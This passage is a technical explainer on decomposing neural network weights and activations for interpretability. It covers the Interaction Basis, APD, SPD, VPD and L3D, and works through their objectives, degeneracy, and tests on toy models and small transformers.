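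Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues then measured how strongly each feature influences those in the next layer. They removed the weakest connections until the network's performance began to suffer, which shows how sparse its interactions are. For comparison they used principal component analysis, which corresponds roughly to the first step alone. The results depended on the kind of model:

| Network | Result compared with principal components |
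|---|---|
| Small transformer trained on modular addition | Isolated the features relevant to the computation, and the map of connections helped to explain them |
| Image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 | Features more relevant to the computation and connected more sparsely |
| Language models Tinystories-1M and GPT2-small | Connections sparser in some cases but still fairly dense, and features no easier to interpret |

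Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues conclude that the method in its current form is not suitable for large language models.

This may be because the method removes only some of the freedom. Shirodkar (2026) notes in *Dead Directions* that the Interaction Basis eliminates linear dependence among activations and among gradients, but not the freedom to mix neurons that fire on the same inputs. It also relies on first derivatives, which can miss higher-order effects.

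Another possibility is that the basis has too few features. The method finds at most as many features as the layer has dimensions, but language models may represent many more by letting them overlap (superposition). In that case, no change of basis could give each feature its own coordinate, even with every free direction removed. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. They show that removing known degeneracies was not enough to make these two language models interpretable, but they don't show that the models have no definite mechanism.

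## Parameter decomposition and the freedom its objective leaves

The Interaction Basis gives a network's activations new coordinates. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's weights into parts, only a few of which the network needs on any one input. Many different sets of parts add up to the same weights, and the method must select one.

### From attributions to adversaries

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025. Their starting point is the principle of minimum description length, according to which the best description of some data is the shortest one. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate, but they consider it needlessly long, because single neurons often take part in several unrelated computations. They treat the weights as one long vector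 and look for vectors with three properties:

- **Faithfulness.** The vectors sum to the network's weights.
- **Minimality.** As few of them as possible suffice to reproduce the network's output on a given input.
- **Simplicity.** Each involves as little computational machinery as possible.

In their example, a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. They contend that a single vector in weight space implements this fact. On inputs where the network uses the fact, moving the weights along that vector changes the output. On all other inputs the vector is a degenerate direction, so we can remove it and the output stays the same.

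For each batch of inputs, APD carries out the following steps:

1. Run the network and use gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output.
2. Add up only the k parts with the largest estimates, and run the network with these weights.
3. Adjust those parts so that the output matches the original network's.

In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also train the parts to match some of the original network's hidden activations, because the parts might otherwise produce the right output by a different computation. To keep the active parts simple, they penalise the rank of each part's weight matrices, which is the number of independent directions a matrix can read from and write to. Gradient descent can't minimise rank directly because rank changes only in whole steps, so they instead penalise the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power p between 0 and 1.

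APD takes a lot of memory and compute because every part is as large as the network itself. It also requires choosing k in advance, and its gradient estimates can poorly predict the effect of removing a part completely. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addresses all of these problems with a method called SPD, which splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. A subcomponent of a 768-by-768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers to store instead of 589,824. SPD replaces the gradient estimates and the fixed k with a learned score for each subcomponent, called its causal importance, and tests the scores by removing subcomponents at random.

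In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), the version they applied to the small language model from the opening section. VPD also searches for the most damaging ways to remove subcomponents and penalizes subcomponents that the network uses too often.

### The objective, term by term

A subcomponent is a product u vᵀ of two vectors. It reads one number from the incoming activations x, the dot product v·x, and adds that multiple of u to the output of the layer. VPD writes a weight matrix W as

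W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave over. The sum is therefore exact by definition. A penalty on the squared entries of Δ keeps it small.

The causal importance g of a subcomponent on a given token limits how far the method may turn the subcomponent down there. The method multiplies the subcomponent by a number called a mask,

m = g + (1 − g)·r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g = 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays in place. If g = 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, so the output has to survive full removal, partial removal and no removal at all. The remainder Δ always has g = 0. These limits apply to all subcomponents together, so the output must stay nearly the same for every combination of values of r.

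There are infinitely many combinations to test, so SPD draws the values of r at random. VPD does this too, but it also runs an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts r by gradient ascent to push the output as far as possible from the original network's. The scores come from neural networks trained alongside the subcomponents. SPD gives each subcomponent a tiny network whose only input is the number v·x, whereas VPD uses a single transformer that takes the activations from all layers as input.

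If the objective contained only these terms, the scoring network could give every subcomponent an importance of 1 and never remove anything. A penalty on g^p, summed over the subcomponents, pushes the scores down. The frequency penalty adds s·log₂(1 + s) for each subcomponent, where s is that subcomponent's total g^p over all tokens in a batch.

| Term in VPD | What it penalises | Coefficient for the language model |
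|---|---|---|
| Remainder | Mean squared entries of Δ | 10,000,000 |
| Random removal | KL divergence from the original output with random r | 0.5 |
| Adversarial removal | KL divergence with r chosen to do the most damage | 0.5 |
| Importance | Sum of g^p over subcomponents, per token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Sum of s·log₂(1 + s) over subcomponents, per token | 0.0001 |

The resulting decomposition depends on the coefficients in the objective. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, if the coefficient on importance is too high, the decomposition reproduces the network badly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are in use at once.

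### Summing to the weights fixes almost nothing

Let the columns of U be the vectors u and those of V the vectors v, so that W = UVᵀ when Δ is 0. For any invertible matrix A with matching dimensions,

UVᵀ = (UA)(A⁻¹Vᵀ),

which is the algebra behind the change of basis inside an attention head. Each choice of A gives another set of subcomponents with the same sum, apart from choices that only reorder or rescale the pairs u and v.

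A value matrix W in the language model has 768 rows and columns and up to 1,024 subcomponents. With all 1,024, U and V together contain 1,572,864 numbers. Requiring the subcomponents to sum to W imposes 589,824 conditions, and another 1,024 dimensions only rescale each u against its v, which leaves the subcomponents unchanged. That leaves 982,016 independent directions in which the subcomponents can change while their sum stays equal to W.

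A made-up example with two dimensions shows what the other terms have to achieve. Suppose that the network just copies its input, so W is the 2×2 identity matrix. Here are three ways to write it as a sum of two rank-one matrices:

- **Axis pair:** [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]]
- **45° pair:** [[½, ½], [½, ½]] + [[½, −½], [−½, ½]]
- **Slanted pair:** [[1, −1], [0, 0]] + [[0, 1], [0, 1]]

Each matrix in the axis pair copies one coordinate of the input. Each matrix in the 45° pair copies the input's component along one diagonal. We could do the same with any two perpendicular directions, and the slanted pair shows that the directions needn't be perpendicular.

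### How the data can single out a basis

We can use the removal rule to see which of these pairs scores best. The made-up network's output is the sum of its subcomponents' outputs, so removing one subtracts (v·x)u. If the output must stay exactly the same, a subcomponent is unimportant on an input only if v·x = 0. The table shows what each subcomponent contributes.

| Input | Axis pair | Parts needed | 45° pair | Parts needed |
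|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) and (0, 0) | 1 | (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) | 2 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 0) and (0, 2) | 1 | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | 2 |
| (3, 2) | (3, 0) and (0, 2) | 2 | (2.5, 2.5) and (0.5, −0.5) | 2 |
| (2, 2) | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 2 | (2, 2) and (0, 0) | 1 |

If every input has only one active coordinate, like (3, 0) or (0, 2), the axis pair needs one part per input and the 45° pair needs two, so the importance penalty favours the axis pair. No other decomposition does as well. To need only one part per input, a decomposition must have exactly one part that responds to (3, 0) and exactly one that responds to (0, 2). These must be different parts, because a rank-one part writes in a single direction and the two outputs point in different directions. So one part reads only the first coordinate and copies it, and another does the same for the second.

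The same reasoning works for any matrix W if each input has one active coordinate and the decomposition must reproduce the layer's own output exactly. The best decomposition has one part for each column of W, and it is unique if no column is zero and no two columns are parallel.

Suppose instead that the two coordinates are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. The probability that v·x = 0 is then 0, so the network needs every part on every input. At least two parts are needed because the identity has rank two, and every pair that sums to the identity meets this minimum. The frequency penalty doesn't favor any of these pairs either, since every part is always in use.

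Allowing small errors doesn't remove the ambiguity. The method might then drop a part on inputs where it contributes little, which could favour some pairs over others, but rotating any decomposition of the identity still gives another with the same loss. The loss stays the same because this distribution and the squared error are the same in every direction, provided the scoring network can represent the rotated scores equally well. No finite set of rank-one matrices stays the same under all rotations, so there can't be a single best set.

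APD's simplicity penalty would narrow the choice a little further. Each matrix in the axis and 45° pairs has a singular value of 1, while each matrix in the slanted pair has a singular value of √2 ≈ 1.41. With p = 0.5, the penalty totals 2 for each perpendicular pair and 2.38 for the slanted one. It therefore rules out slanted pairs but leaves every perpendicular pair tied.

For data between these extremes, the preference can be very weak. If both coordinates are active on a fraction q of the inputs and only one is active on the rest, the axis pair needs 1 + q parts on average, while the 45° pair nearly always needs two. At q = 0.95, the axis pair is better by only 0.05 parts per input, a difference that could easily be outweighed by other terms of the objective or obscured by training noise.

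In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan raised the same problem with Sharkey, a co-author of all three papers, using a car as the example. The steering wheel and the speedometer are both in use whenever the car is moving, so a method that looks for parts used at different times might treat them as one part. Sharkey replied that the answer depends on which function of the car one wants to explain. If only getting from A to B matters, removing the speedometer usually changes little. He agreed that separating all the mechanisms requires inputs on which some are used without the others.

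He also described a three-layer network in which every ReLU is active on all the data, so it acts as three linear maps in a row. APD could do no better than list them. In such a case, the data contain no evidence for a finer division, whatever the weights are.

### Removing parts in any combination

The importance penalty works only because unimportant parts must be removable in any combination. To show why, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that amounts to a lookup table. For each training input, we make up a part that gives the right output on that input by itself. We give it an importance of 1 on that input and 0 on all others. One last part, with importance 0 on every input, makes the parts sum to the network's weights. If we always removed all the unimportant parts together, this decomposition would be perfect, with only one important part per input, even though we could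 build it without looking at how the network works.

The 2 × 2 identity matrix gives a small example of this trick. Take five unit vectors f₁, …, f₅ that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and suppose every input is a multiple of one of them. The part fᵢfᵢᵀ copies fᵢ exactly, so each input needs only one part. The five parts add up to 2.5 times the identity, so we add a filler of −1.5 times the identity to correct the sum. But if we keep only f₁f₁ᵀ and the filler on the input f₁, the output is f₁ − 1.5f₁ = −0.5f₁. The filler therefore isn't removable in the required sense, and the objective penalises the decomposition.

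The rule also lets us combine explanations of single inputs. If one set of parts suffices for one input and another set suffices for a second, a network with both sets still gives about the right output on each.

A harder case is when two parts, A and B, cancel by pushing the output equally far in opposite directions. Removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the output. Under a looser rule that removed all unimportant parts at once, both could count as unimportant, but Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important.

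At x = −2, three neurons in the four-neuron network from the opening section contribute 4, −3 and −1 to an output of 0. If each neuron's output weight is a separate part, removing any one of these three parts changes the output. Removing the one that contributes 4, for example, changes it to −4. All three parts are therefore important, and their scores show a cancellation that the two-neuron network doesn't have.

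But the method also chooses the parts. The four output weights, (2, −1, 1, −1), form a single-row matrix, which already has rank one. If we keep the row as one part, we can remove any fraction of it at x = −2, because scaling an output of 0 leaves it at 0. The network needs this part only when x is positive. Splitting the row into neurons adds important parts when x is negative and saves nothing elsewhere, so the objective favours the single part. Its importance score shows only when the output depends on the row. Unlike separate scores for the neurons, it doesn't show how the layer computes its output, so it misses the cancellation, although anyone can still find that by looking at the neurons.

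Bushnaq and colleagues also consider the rule too strict if enforced completely. A network in superposition has more circuits than neurons, and the circuits unused on a given input still add small random errors. If 1,000 unused circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01, the total error is typically about 0.3, but an adversary that removes only the circuits with negative errors raises it to about 5. This can break the output even if the decomposition has correctly identified every circuit.

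For this reason, when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same values of r for every sequence in a batch. It can then exploit systematic faults but not accidental errors on one input. To save compute, the adversary used in training keeps its values of r from batch to batch and updates them a few times at each training step. The measured error depends heavily on how many steps the adversary is given. For the language model, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition should have. Researchers therefore have to choose how strictly to apply the condition "removable in any combination".

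### When one simple part does several jobs

The importance penalty depends on how many parts are in use, regardless of how much each one does. Without a limit on the parts, the best decomposition would be the whole network as a single part. Restricting the parts to rank one rules this out, but a rank-one matrix can still combine unrelated computations.

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a theoretical construction known as ping pong superposition, which fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is active at a time, and the circuits come in groups of eight that share the same origin neurons or the same target neurons. If eight circuits write in the same direction u, their sum is

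u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ + … + u v₈ᵀ = u (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₈)ᵀ,

which is still a rank-one matrix. Eight matrices can therefore absorb all 64 circuits. The network needs one part per input whether we use the eight matrices or the 64 circuits, so the importance penalty can't tell the difference. This is the exception noted above for columns of W that are parallel.

The frequency penalty breaks the tie. Suppose a batch contains 6,400 tokens and the network uses each circuit on 100 of them.

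| Decomposition | Parts | Uses of each part | Importance penalty per token | Frequency penalty per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of eight combined | 8 | 800 | 1 | log₂ 801 ≈ 9.65 |
| Circuits separate | 64 | 100 | 1 | log₂ 101 ≈ 6.66 |

Separating the circuits leaves the importance penalty unchanged and lowers the frequency penalty by 3, because each part is used one eighth as often.

Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in practice before they added the penalty. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether v·x was strongly positive or strongly negative. For example, suppose a subcomponent writes v·x to one ReLU neuron and −(v·x) to another. Only the first neuron fires when v·x is positive, and only the second fires when it is negative. If we split the subcomponent into one part for each neuron, the part for the silent neuron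 can be removed on any input, since that neuron stays at 0 without it. Each input still needs one part, but each part is used half as often as the original subcomponent.

The penalty doesn't lead to endless splitting. If we split a subcomponent into two halves that read and write the same directions, the network needs both halves whenever it needed the original, so both penalties double.

The exact formula for the penalty comes partly from an argument about precision. Rounding a subcomponent's weights causes some error on every token where the network uses it. Keeping the total error in a batch below a fixed limit requires storing frequently used subcomponents more precisely, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of how often they are used. However, Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the formula largely by trying alternatives.

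### Grouping subcomponents into components

When subcomponents are always used together, the choice of basis may not matter. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues insert an identity matrix into the middle of a toy network, and their method splits it into two rank-one matrices that sum to the identity. They explain that the subcomponents of another toy network's output matrix need not align with any particular basis, which they consider harmless because the subcomponents always act together and sum to the right matrix.

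The object to identify is then the sum, which they call a component. In the made-up example with normally distributed inputs, the axis pair and the 45° pair both sum to the identity matrix, so they belong to the same component. Rotating the pair is like changing the basis of the values inside an attention head, and it gives no reason to call the mechanism ambiguous.

For toy networks whose mechanisms are known, the right groups are easy to spot. Language models need a rule. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues choose groups that minimise a description length,

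Σ s·(log₂ k + α·rank),

where the sum runs over the k groups, s is the number of tokens on which the network needs at least one member of the group, and the rank is the number of subcomponents in the group. Each use of a group costs log₂ k bits to say which group it is, plus an amount for describing its contents. The number α sets the price of that description.

Suppose that two subcomponents are in use equally often, and let c be the fraction of one's uses on which the other is also in use. Merging them lowers the description length if

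α < (c / (1 − c)) · (log₂ k) / 2.

With 10,000 groups, merging pays off for the following values of α:

| Fraction of uses shared, c | Merge if α is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 59.8 |
| 1 | Any value |

So the rule always merges two parts of the identity matrix that are both used on every input. Whether it merges parts that are only sometimes used together depends on α, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. They found that subcomponents usually made sense on their own, and rarely used the groups in their analysis.

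The search for groups also involves chance. It starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It favours merges that lower its objective more, but with the setting that Bushnaq and colleagues use, it picks the best available merge about 18% of the time. This randomness helps the search avoid getting stuck, but two searches can end with different groups even when they start from the same subcomponents.

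Their rule counts only subcomponents that are used on the same token, so it can miss mechanisms that span several tokens. An induction head, for example, may use its query and key subcomponents at different positions.

Grouping subcomponents after training may also lead to different conclusions about what the network needs on a given input than grouping them during training. The adversary can turn down separate subcomponents independently, but once they form a component, a single mask applies to all of them. For example, the parts A and B that cancel exactly are both important as separate subcomponents, but they are removable as one component because any multiple of their sum is 0. Bushnaq and colleagues note that grouping after training makes their test stricter than necessary, and they suggest grouping during training as a possible improvement.

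### Which choices could change

Sharkey told Filan that the fundamental idea is to decompose the weights into directions in weight space, and that in this family of methods the parts sum to the original network. He was not attached to the gradient estimates or the definition of simplicity, and he wanted to move away from fixing the number of active parts in advance. One reason to look for another measure of simplicity was that summing ranks layer by layer treats layers as natural boundaries, although a mechanism may span several layers. He hoped that APD would be the first of many such methods, and he thought there might be ways to decompose a network other than into parts that sum to its weights.

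SPD and VPD have since replaced the gradient estimates, the fixed number of parts and the simplicity penalty, but kept the requirement that the parts sum to the original weights. That requirement alone leaves hundreds of thousands of free directions in a single matrix. The researchers expect to revise the terms that remove this freedom.

| Choice in VPD | Why it may change |
|---|---|
| Frequency penalty | Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that it, or any of the other losses, is the best choice |
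| Rank-one subcomponents | Rank is only a proxy for simplicity, and it may fail in ways that nobody has noticed yet |
| Exponent p | It is a smooth substitute for counting the scores above 0 |
| Scores close to 0 or 1 | Subcomponents affect the output by degrees, so a sliding cut-off might describe them better |
| Grouping | The value of α is largely untested, and the rule ignores links between tokens |

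The language model's decomposition starts with an exponent of p = 2, which is easier to optimise, and lowers p steadily to 0.4. A subcomponent with importance 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty at the start and 0.40 at the end, so the objective penalises the use of many slightly important subcomponents much more heavily late in training. The subcomponents that training finds may therefore depend on this schedule as well as on the final objective.

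A deeper problem, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, is that VPD measures the wrong kind of simplicity. They want a short description of the computation that turns an input into an output, including its nonlinear steps, but they minimise the length of a description of the weights in use. They know of no principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

### What a uniqueness theorem would need

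No theorem can guarantee a single best set of subcomponents for every network and every dataset, because in the made-up example of an identity matrix with normally distributed inputs, infinitely many sets are equally good. A theorem would need a condition on the data, such as enough inputs that use one of any two mechanisms without the other, and it would have to count sets that differ only by a change of basis within a group as the same. The argument about the columns of W is a very simple result of this kind. It assumes a linear layer, one active coordinate per input and exact outputs. In a language model, by contrast, later layers can hide some differences, many features are active at once, and the method tolerates errors.

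A proof that the best decomposition is unique would not show that it is the right one. When Filan asked whether the method assumes that a true decomposition exists, Sharkey said he hadn't made up his mind. Someone who designs a toy network knows how they intended it to work, but other descriptions with more parts, or more complicated parts, may also be correct. On that view, the best description is the shortest, and there may be no further fact about which one is true.

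Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that VPD has "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all faithful to the network's mechanisms. They suspect that this is connected with the degeneracy of neural networks, since training finds a good solution more easily when there are many. All else being equal, they would like different VPD runs to agree, but they consider faithfulness to the network's mechanisms closer to what a decomposition method should achieve.

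## Tests of decomposition on small networks with known mechanisms

To check whether a decomposition method finds a network's mechanisms, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know. Most tests so far use toy models, tiny networks trained on artificial tasks. Researchers usually work out the expected answer by analysing the task and the trained network, so it is only as reliable as that analysis. Other researchers have since disputed the expected answer in one of the main tests.

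### Five inputs in two dimensions

The toy model of superposition has more inputs than hidden dimensions. It compresses its input x with a matrix W and tries to reconstruct it by computing

ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Braun and colleagues applied APD to two versions of the network, one with 5 inputs and 2 hidden dimensions and one with 40 inputs and 10 hidden dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues later applied SPD to both. Each input is 0 with probability 0.95 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

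Training often arranges the five columns of W like the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose each column has length 1.2 and every entry of b is −0.445. If only the first input is on, with value 1, the first output is 1.44 − 0.445 = 0.995. The two neighbouring columns give ReLU(1.44·cos 72° − 0.445) = 0, and the other two also give 0. If we delete every column except the first, the first output is still 0.995 and the others are ReLU(−0.445) = 0. The network therefore needs only the first column for this input.

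Braun and colleagues therefore expected one part per input, containing that input's column of W and zeros elsewhere. These parts sum to W, each has rank one, and the network needs few of them at a time. The data are another reason to expect this decomposition. The previous section showed that a linear layer has a single best decomposition, by columns, when each input has one active coordinate, and 90% of the five-input network's examples with at least one input on have exactly one on.

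To score the result, both papers match each column of W with the part whose corresponding column points most nearly in the same direction. They average the cosine similarities of these pairs, which is a version of the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) that compares parts with the expected answer instead of with another run. They also average the ratio of the matching column's length to the original's.

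| Network | MMCS, APD | MMCS, SPD | Length ratio, APD | Length ratio, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 hidden dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 hidden dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 and 2, with an extra identity matrix | Not recovered | 1.000 | Not recovered | 0.992 |
| 40 and 10, with an extra identity matrix | Not recovered | 1.000 | Not recovered | 1.031 |

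APD found the right directions, but its columns were 7% to 11% too short. Its penalty on singular values can shorten them. If a column has length 1.2, APD can lower the penalty by keeping 1.07 in the part that is active for a given input and leaving the other 0.13 in inactive parts. The parts still sum to W, and the output is only slightly wrong. SPD has no such penalty, and the shrinkage almost disappears.

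The MMCS alone can't show that a method has separated the columns. A single part equal to the whole matrix W would score exactly 1 on both measures, because each of its columns matches the original. Restricting parts to rank one helps, but one part could still match two columns that point in opposite directions. In the five-input network, the evidence for separation is that SPD started with 20 subcomponents and ended with 5 of noticeable size, each containing one column.

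SPD also split the identity matrix inserted into each of the last two networks into the fewest subcomponents that can sum to it, 2 in the small network and 10 in the larger one.

APD was fragile in the five-input network. To get the reported result, Braun and colleagues had to compute the attributions from the decomposed model instead of the original, a change that didn't help elsewhere. SPD needed less tuning, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that its results on the two basic networks held up across training seeds.

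### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

The second toy model has 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1 and nonzero with probability 0.01. A fixed random matrix writes them into a residual stream with 1,000 coordinates. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from the stream through a matrix W_in and adds to it through W_out, and a fixed matrix then maps the stream to 100 outputs. Training pushes output i towards xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). Since the stream already carries xᵢ, the 50 neurons apparently have to compute 100 ReLU functions. Braun and colleagues call this compressed computation and expected one mechanism per function.

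Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 parts, because some parts stop being used during training. For each input, APD found a part that used roughly the same neurons as the original network. They then removed half of the parts at random. The output changed little if they kept the parts for the active inputs, and much more if they removed those too.

Some parts, however, also did part of the work for a second input. Much of this problem came from the number of parts that APD keeps active. Braun and colleagues set it to 1.28 per example, or 2,621 for a batch of 2,048 examples, although such a batch contains only about 2,048 active inputs on average. APD used the surplus by spreading one function over several parts. With 1 per example, this happened less, but more parts performed two complete functions. In a two-layer version of the network, restricting each part to rank one in each matrix largely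 solved both problems.

SPD also split W_in into 100 subcomponents, one per input, which matched the original weights more closely than APD's parts did. For W_out, APD had found about one part per input, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents that acted together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single component of rank 50. They had not known beforehand which answer to expect, but they now think APD's was wrong because the number of active parts was poorly chosen.

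A short calculation supports them. Suppose W_out were the sum of 100 rank-one parts, each sufficient for one input. Dividing out W_out, which has rank 50, turns each part into a 50 × 50 matrix that leaves one vector of activations unchanged. The diagonal entries of such a rank-one matrix sum to 1, so the total over all 100 matrices is 100. But the matrices should add up to the identity, whose diagonal entries sum to 50. APD's parts can have a higher rank, which avoids the contradiction but makes the parts more complicated.

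The calculation doesn't show that SPD's answer is the best one under its own objective. Suppose a network has two neurons, an identity output matrix, and three inputs that produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The axis pair from the previous section needs 1, 1 and 2 parts, while the 45° pair needs 2, 2 and 1, and most other pairs need 2 every time. Similarly, with 50 neurons, we could line up the 50 subcomponents with the activations of 50 chosen inputs. The network would then need only one subcomponent of W_out whenever one of those inputs is positive and the others are 0.

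Bushnaq and colleagues expect that, under ideal conditions, any positive importance coefficient would make the desired decomposition the best one. That seems doubtful for W_out if the desired decomposition has all 50 subcomponents acting on every input. Training may have missed a solution with a lower importance penalty because it is hard to find, or because it has less advantage when the method tolerates small errors.

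The coefficient also affected what SPD found:

| Importance coefficient | W_in | W_out |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Several subcomponents important for the same input | Not the main problem |
| Well chosen | One subcomponent per input | 50 subcomponents that act together |
| Too high | Importance scores well below 1 | About one subcomponent per input |

At the high setting, SPD's division of W_out therefore resembles the one that Bushnaq and colleagues reject in APD. They have reason to reject it here too, because the output at this setting differs more from the original network's.

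### The dispute over compressed computation

Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the network doesn't do what Braun and colleagues designed it to do. The problem is that the random matrix writing the inputs into the stream has 100 directions that are not quite perpendicular. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03, so if x₁ = 1, the stream adds an error of about 0.03, positive or negative, to each of the other 99 outputs. The neurons can lower the loss by correcting these errors as well as by computing ReLU functions.

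If 50 neurons compute 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignore the rest, the average squared error per active input is half the average of ReLU(x)², or 1/12 ≈ 0.083. The trained network gets about 0.06, which seemed to show that its neurons shared the work of all 100 functions. Bhagat and colleagues separated the ReLU part of the task from the mixing of inputs and found that the network's advantage over this baseline grew with the size of the mixing and vanished without it. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it, the loss immediately rose to the baseline or above.

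Bhagat and colleagues also found that the neurons' weights lie mostly in the subspace spanned by the mixing matrix's eigenvectors with the 50 largest eigenvalues. This suggests that the random overlaps shaped what the neurons learned, although the researchers have not fully explained how the network works.

The dispute casts doubt on the expected answer but doesn't show that either decomposition is wrong. Braun and colleagues expected one part per function because they thought the network computed 100 functions. But W_in would probably split into 100 parts whatever the neurons computed, because the 100 inputs have linearly independent directions in the stream and are rarely on together. The argument about columns therefore applies to W_in for almost any weights, including random ones. Finding 100 parts is evidence that the method responds correctly to sparse inputs, but little evidence about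 whether it has identified 100 ReLU functions.

The loss function may be part of the problem too. Under squared error, errors of 0 and 1 on two functions give a total loss of 1, and errors of 0.7 on both give 0.98, so sharing neurons between the functions barely lowers the loss. If the loss were the fourth power of the error, the totals would be 1 and 0.48. A network trained with that loss, and without the mixing, would be under much stronger pressure to share neurons.

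### Mechanisms spread over several layers

A third family of toy models performs the same task with the neurons divided between layers. Braun and colleagues used two layers of 25 neurons for 100 functions. APD found parts with weights in both layers, but more of these parts handled two functions than in the one-layer network.

SPD did better than APD on the same network, and also decomposed one with three layers of 17 neurons and 102 functions, whereas APD had struggled with more than two layers. In both networks, SPD found subcomponents of the input matrices that each served one input, and the neurons for each function were spread over all the layers. The output matrices again formed a single component, with rank 50 or 51. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' contributions were systematically a little too large, which Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain. They also report that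 the results for both networks depended on the random seed, possibly because of unlucky starting points.

Both networks keep the random embedding and the residual connection, so the objection to the one-layer network probably applies to them as well.

Braun and colleagues also built a network by hand, so its mechanisms were known. It takes a number x and four control bits, and outputs the sum of the functions whose bits are on. Each function is a different mixture of a sine and a cosine, approximated by its own 10 neurons, which are usually spread across both layers. The correct decomposition therefore divides the weights into four groups, one for each function.

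This was one of APD's hardest tests. Small changes to the settings changed the results a lot, and Braun and colleagues say they "cherry-picked" the example they show from many runs. Even in that run, some parts contained weights that the original network doesn't have, and some output weights ended up in the wrong part. They suspect the method has more trouble with hand-built networks than with trained ones. Another possible cause is the simplicity penalty, which treats each layer separately and so may discourage a part from having a few weights alone in a layer.

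### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) present a gradient-based method, L3D, in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. As outlined in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025), L3D measures the difference between the network's output and a baseline output, and computes the gradient of this measure with respect to the weights for each input. It then looks for directions in weight space that can reconstruct each input's gradient using only a few directions at a time. These directions can have a rank above one, unlike SPD's subcomponents.

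The layer that copies its two inputs, W = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], shows what such a gradient contains. Let x = (3, 0), let the baseline output be (0, 2), and measure the difference by half the squared distance. The gradient with respect to W is

(Wx − baseline)·xᵀ = [[9, 0], [−6, 0]].

Only the first column of the gradient is nonzero, because the second coordinate of x is zero. Sparse inputs therefore help to separate the columns here too. But the entries in that first column, (9, −6), depend on the baseline, whereas SPD would recover the actual column of weights, (1, 0). The gradient describes a direction in which changing the weights would matter, not what the existing weights contribute.

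L3D's directions need not sum to the original weights. A weight direction that has no first-order effect on any output never appears in the gradients, so L3D ignores that kind of degeneracy. But because it relies on gradients, L3D can miss mechanisms that have a backup, such as the earlier function a + b − ab, whose partial derivatives are both zero at a = b = 1. SPD would detect such a mechanism because it tests removal directly. L3D and SPD may therefore divide the same network differently even when each correctly applies its own criterion.

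### Small transformers

In November 2025, Christensen and Smith extended SPD to transformers. The original version scored a subcomponent's importance using only the activations at one token. But in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the two occurrences of "bank" can have similar activations and may still matter differently for the prediction after "manager". Christensen and Smith therefore let the scoring network use attention to take the other tokens into account.

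Their toy transformer has two layers with one attention head each and no neurons. It reads a sequence of random tokens from a vocabulary of 128, in which a special token S appears once at a random place and again at the end. The correct prediction is the token that followed the first S. For example, after k f S p d S, the answer is p. They expected a circuit with two steps:

1. In the first layer, the position of p attends to the S before it and records that it follows an S.
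2. In the second layer, the final S attends to the position with that record and copies the token p.

SPD found one subcomponent in each query and key matrix, one in the first value matrix and 11 in the second. On average, about 5 of those 11 were active at p. The subcomponents were active mostly at the positions where the expected circuit needs them. When only the important subcomponents were kept, the output was almost identical to the original network's.

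Christensen and Smith also investigated how the first layer finds the preceding S. The key matrix turns a token's position into something that matches the next position. When they left positional information out of p's query, p's attention to S dropped from 1.0 to 0.094. This supports the first step of the circuit without relying on the decomposition's loss.

The attention patterns match less well than the outputs. The KL divergence from the original pattern was 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. This may be because the loss counts only the final prediction, so attention can change freely at positions that don't affect it.

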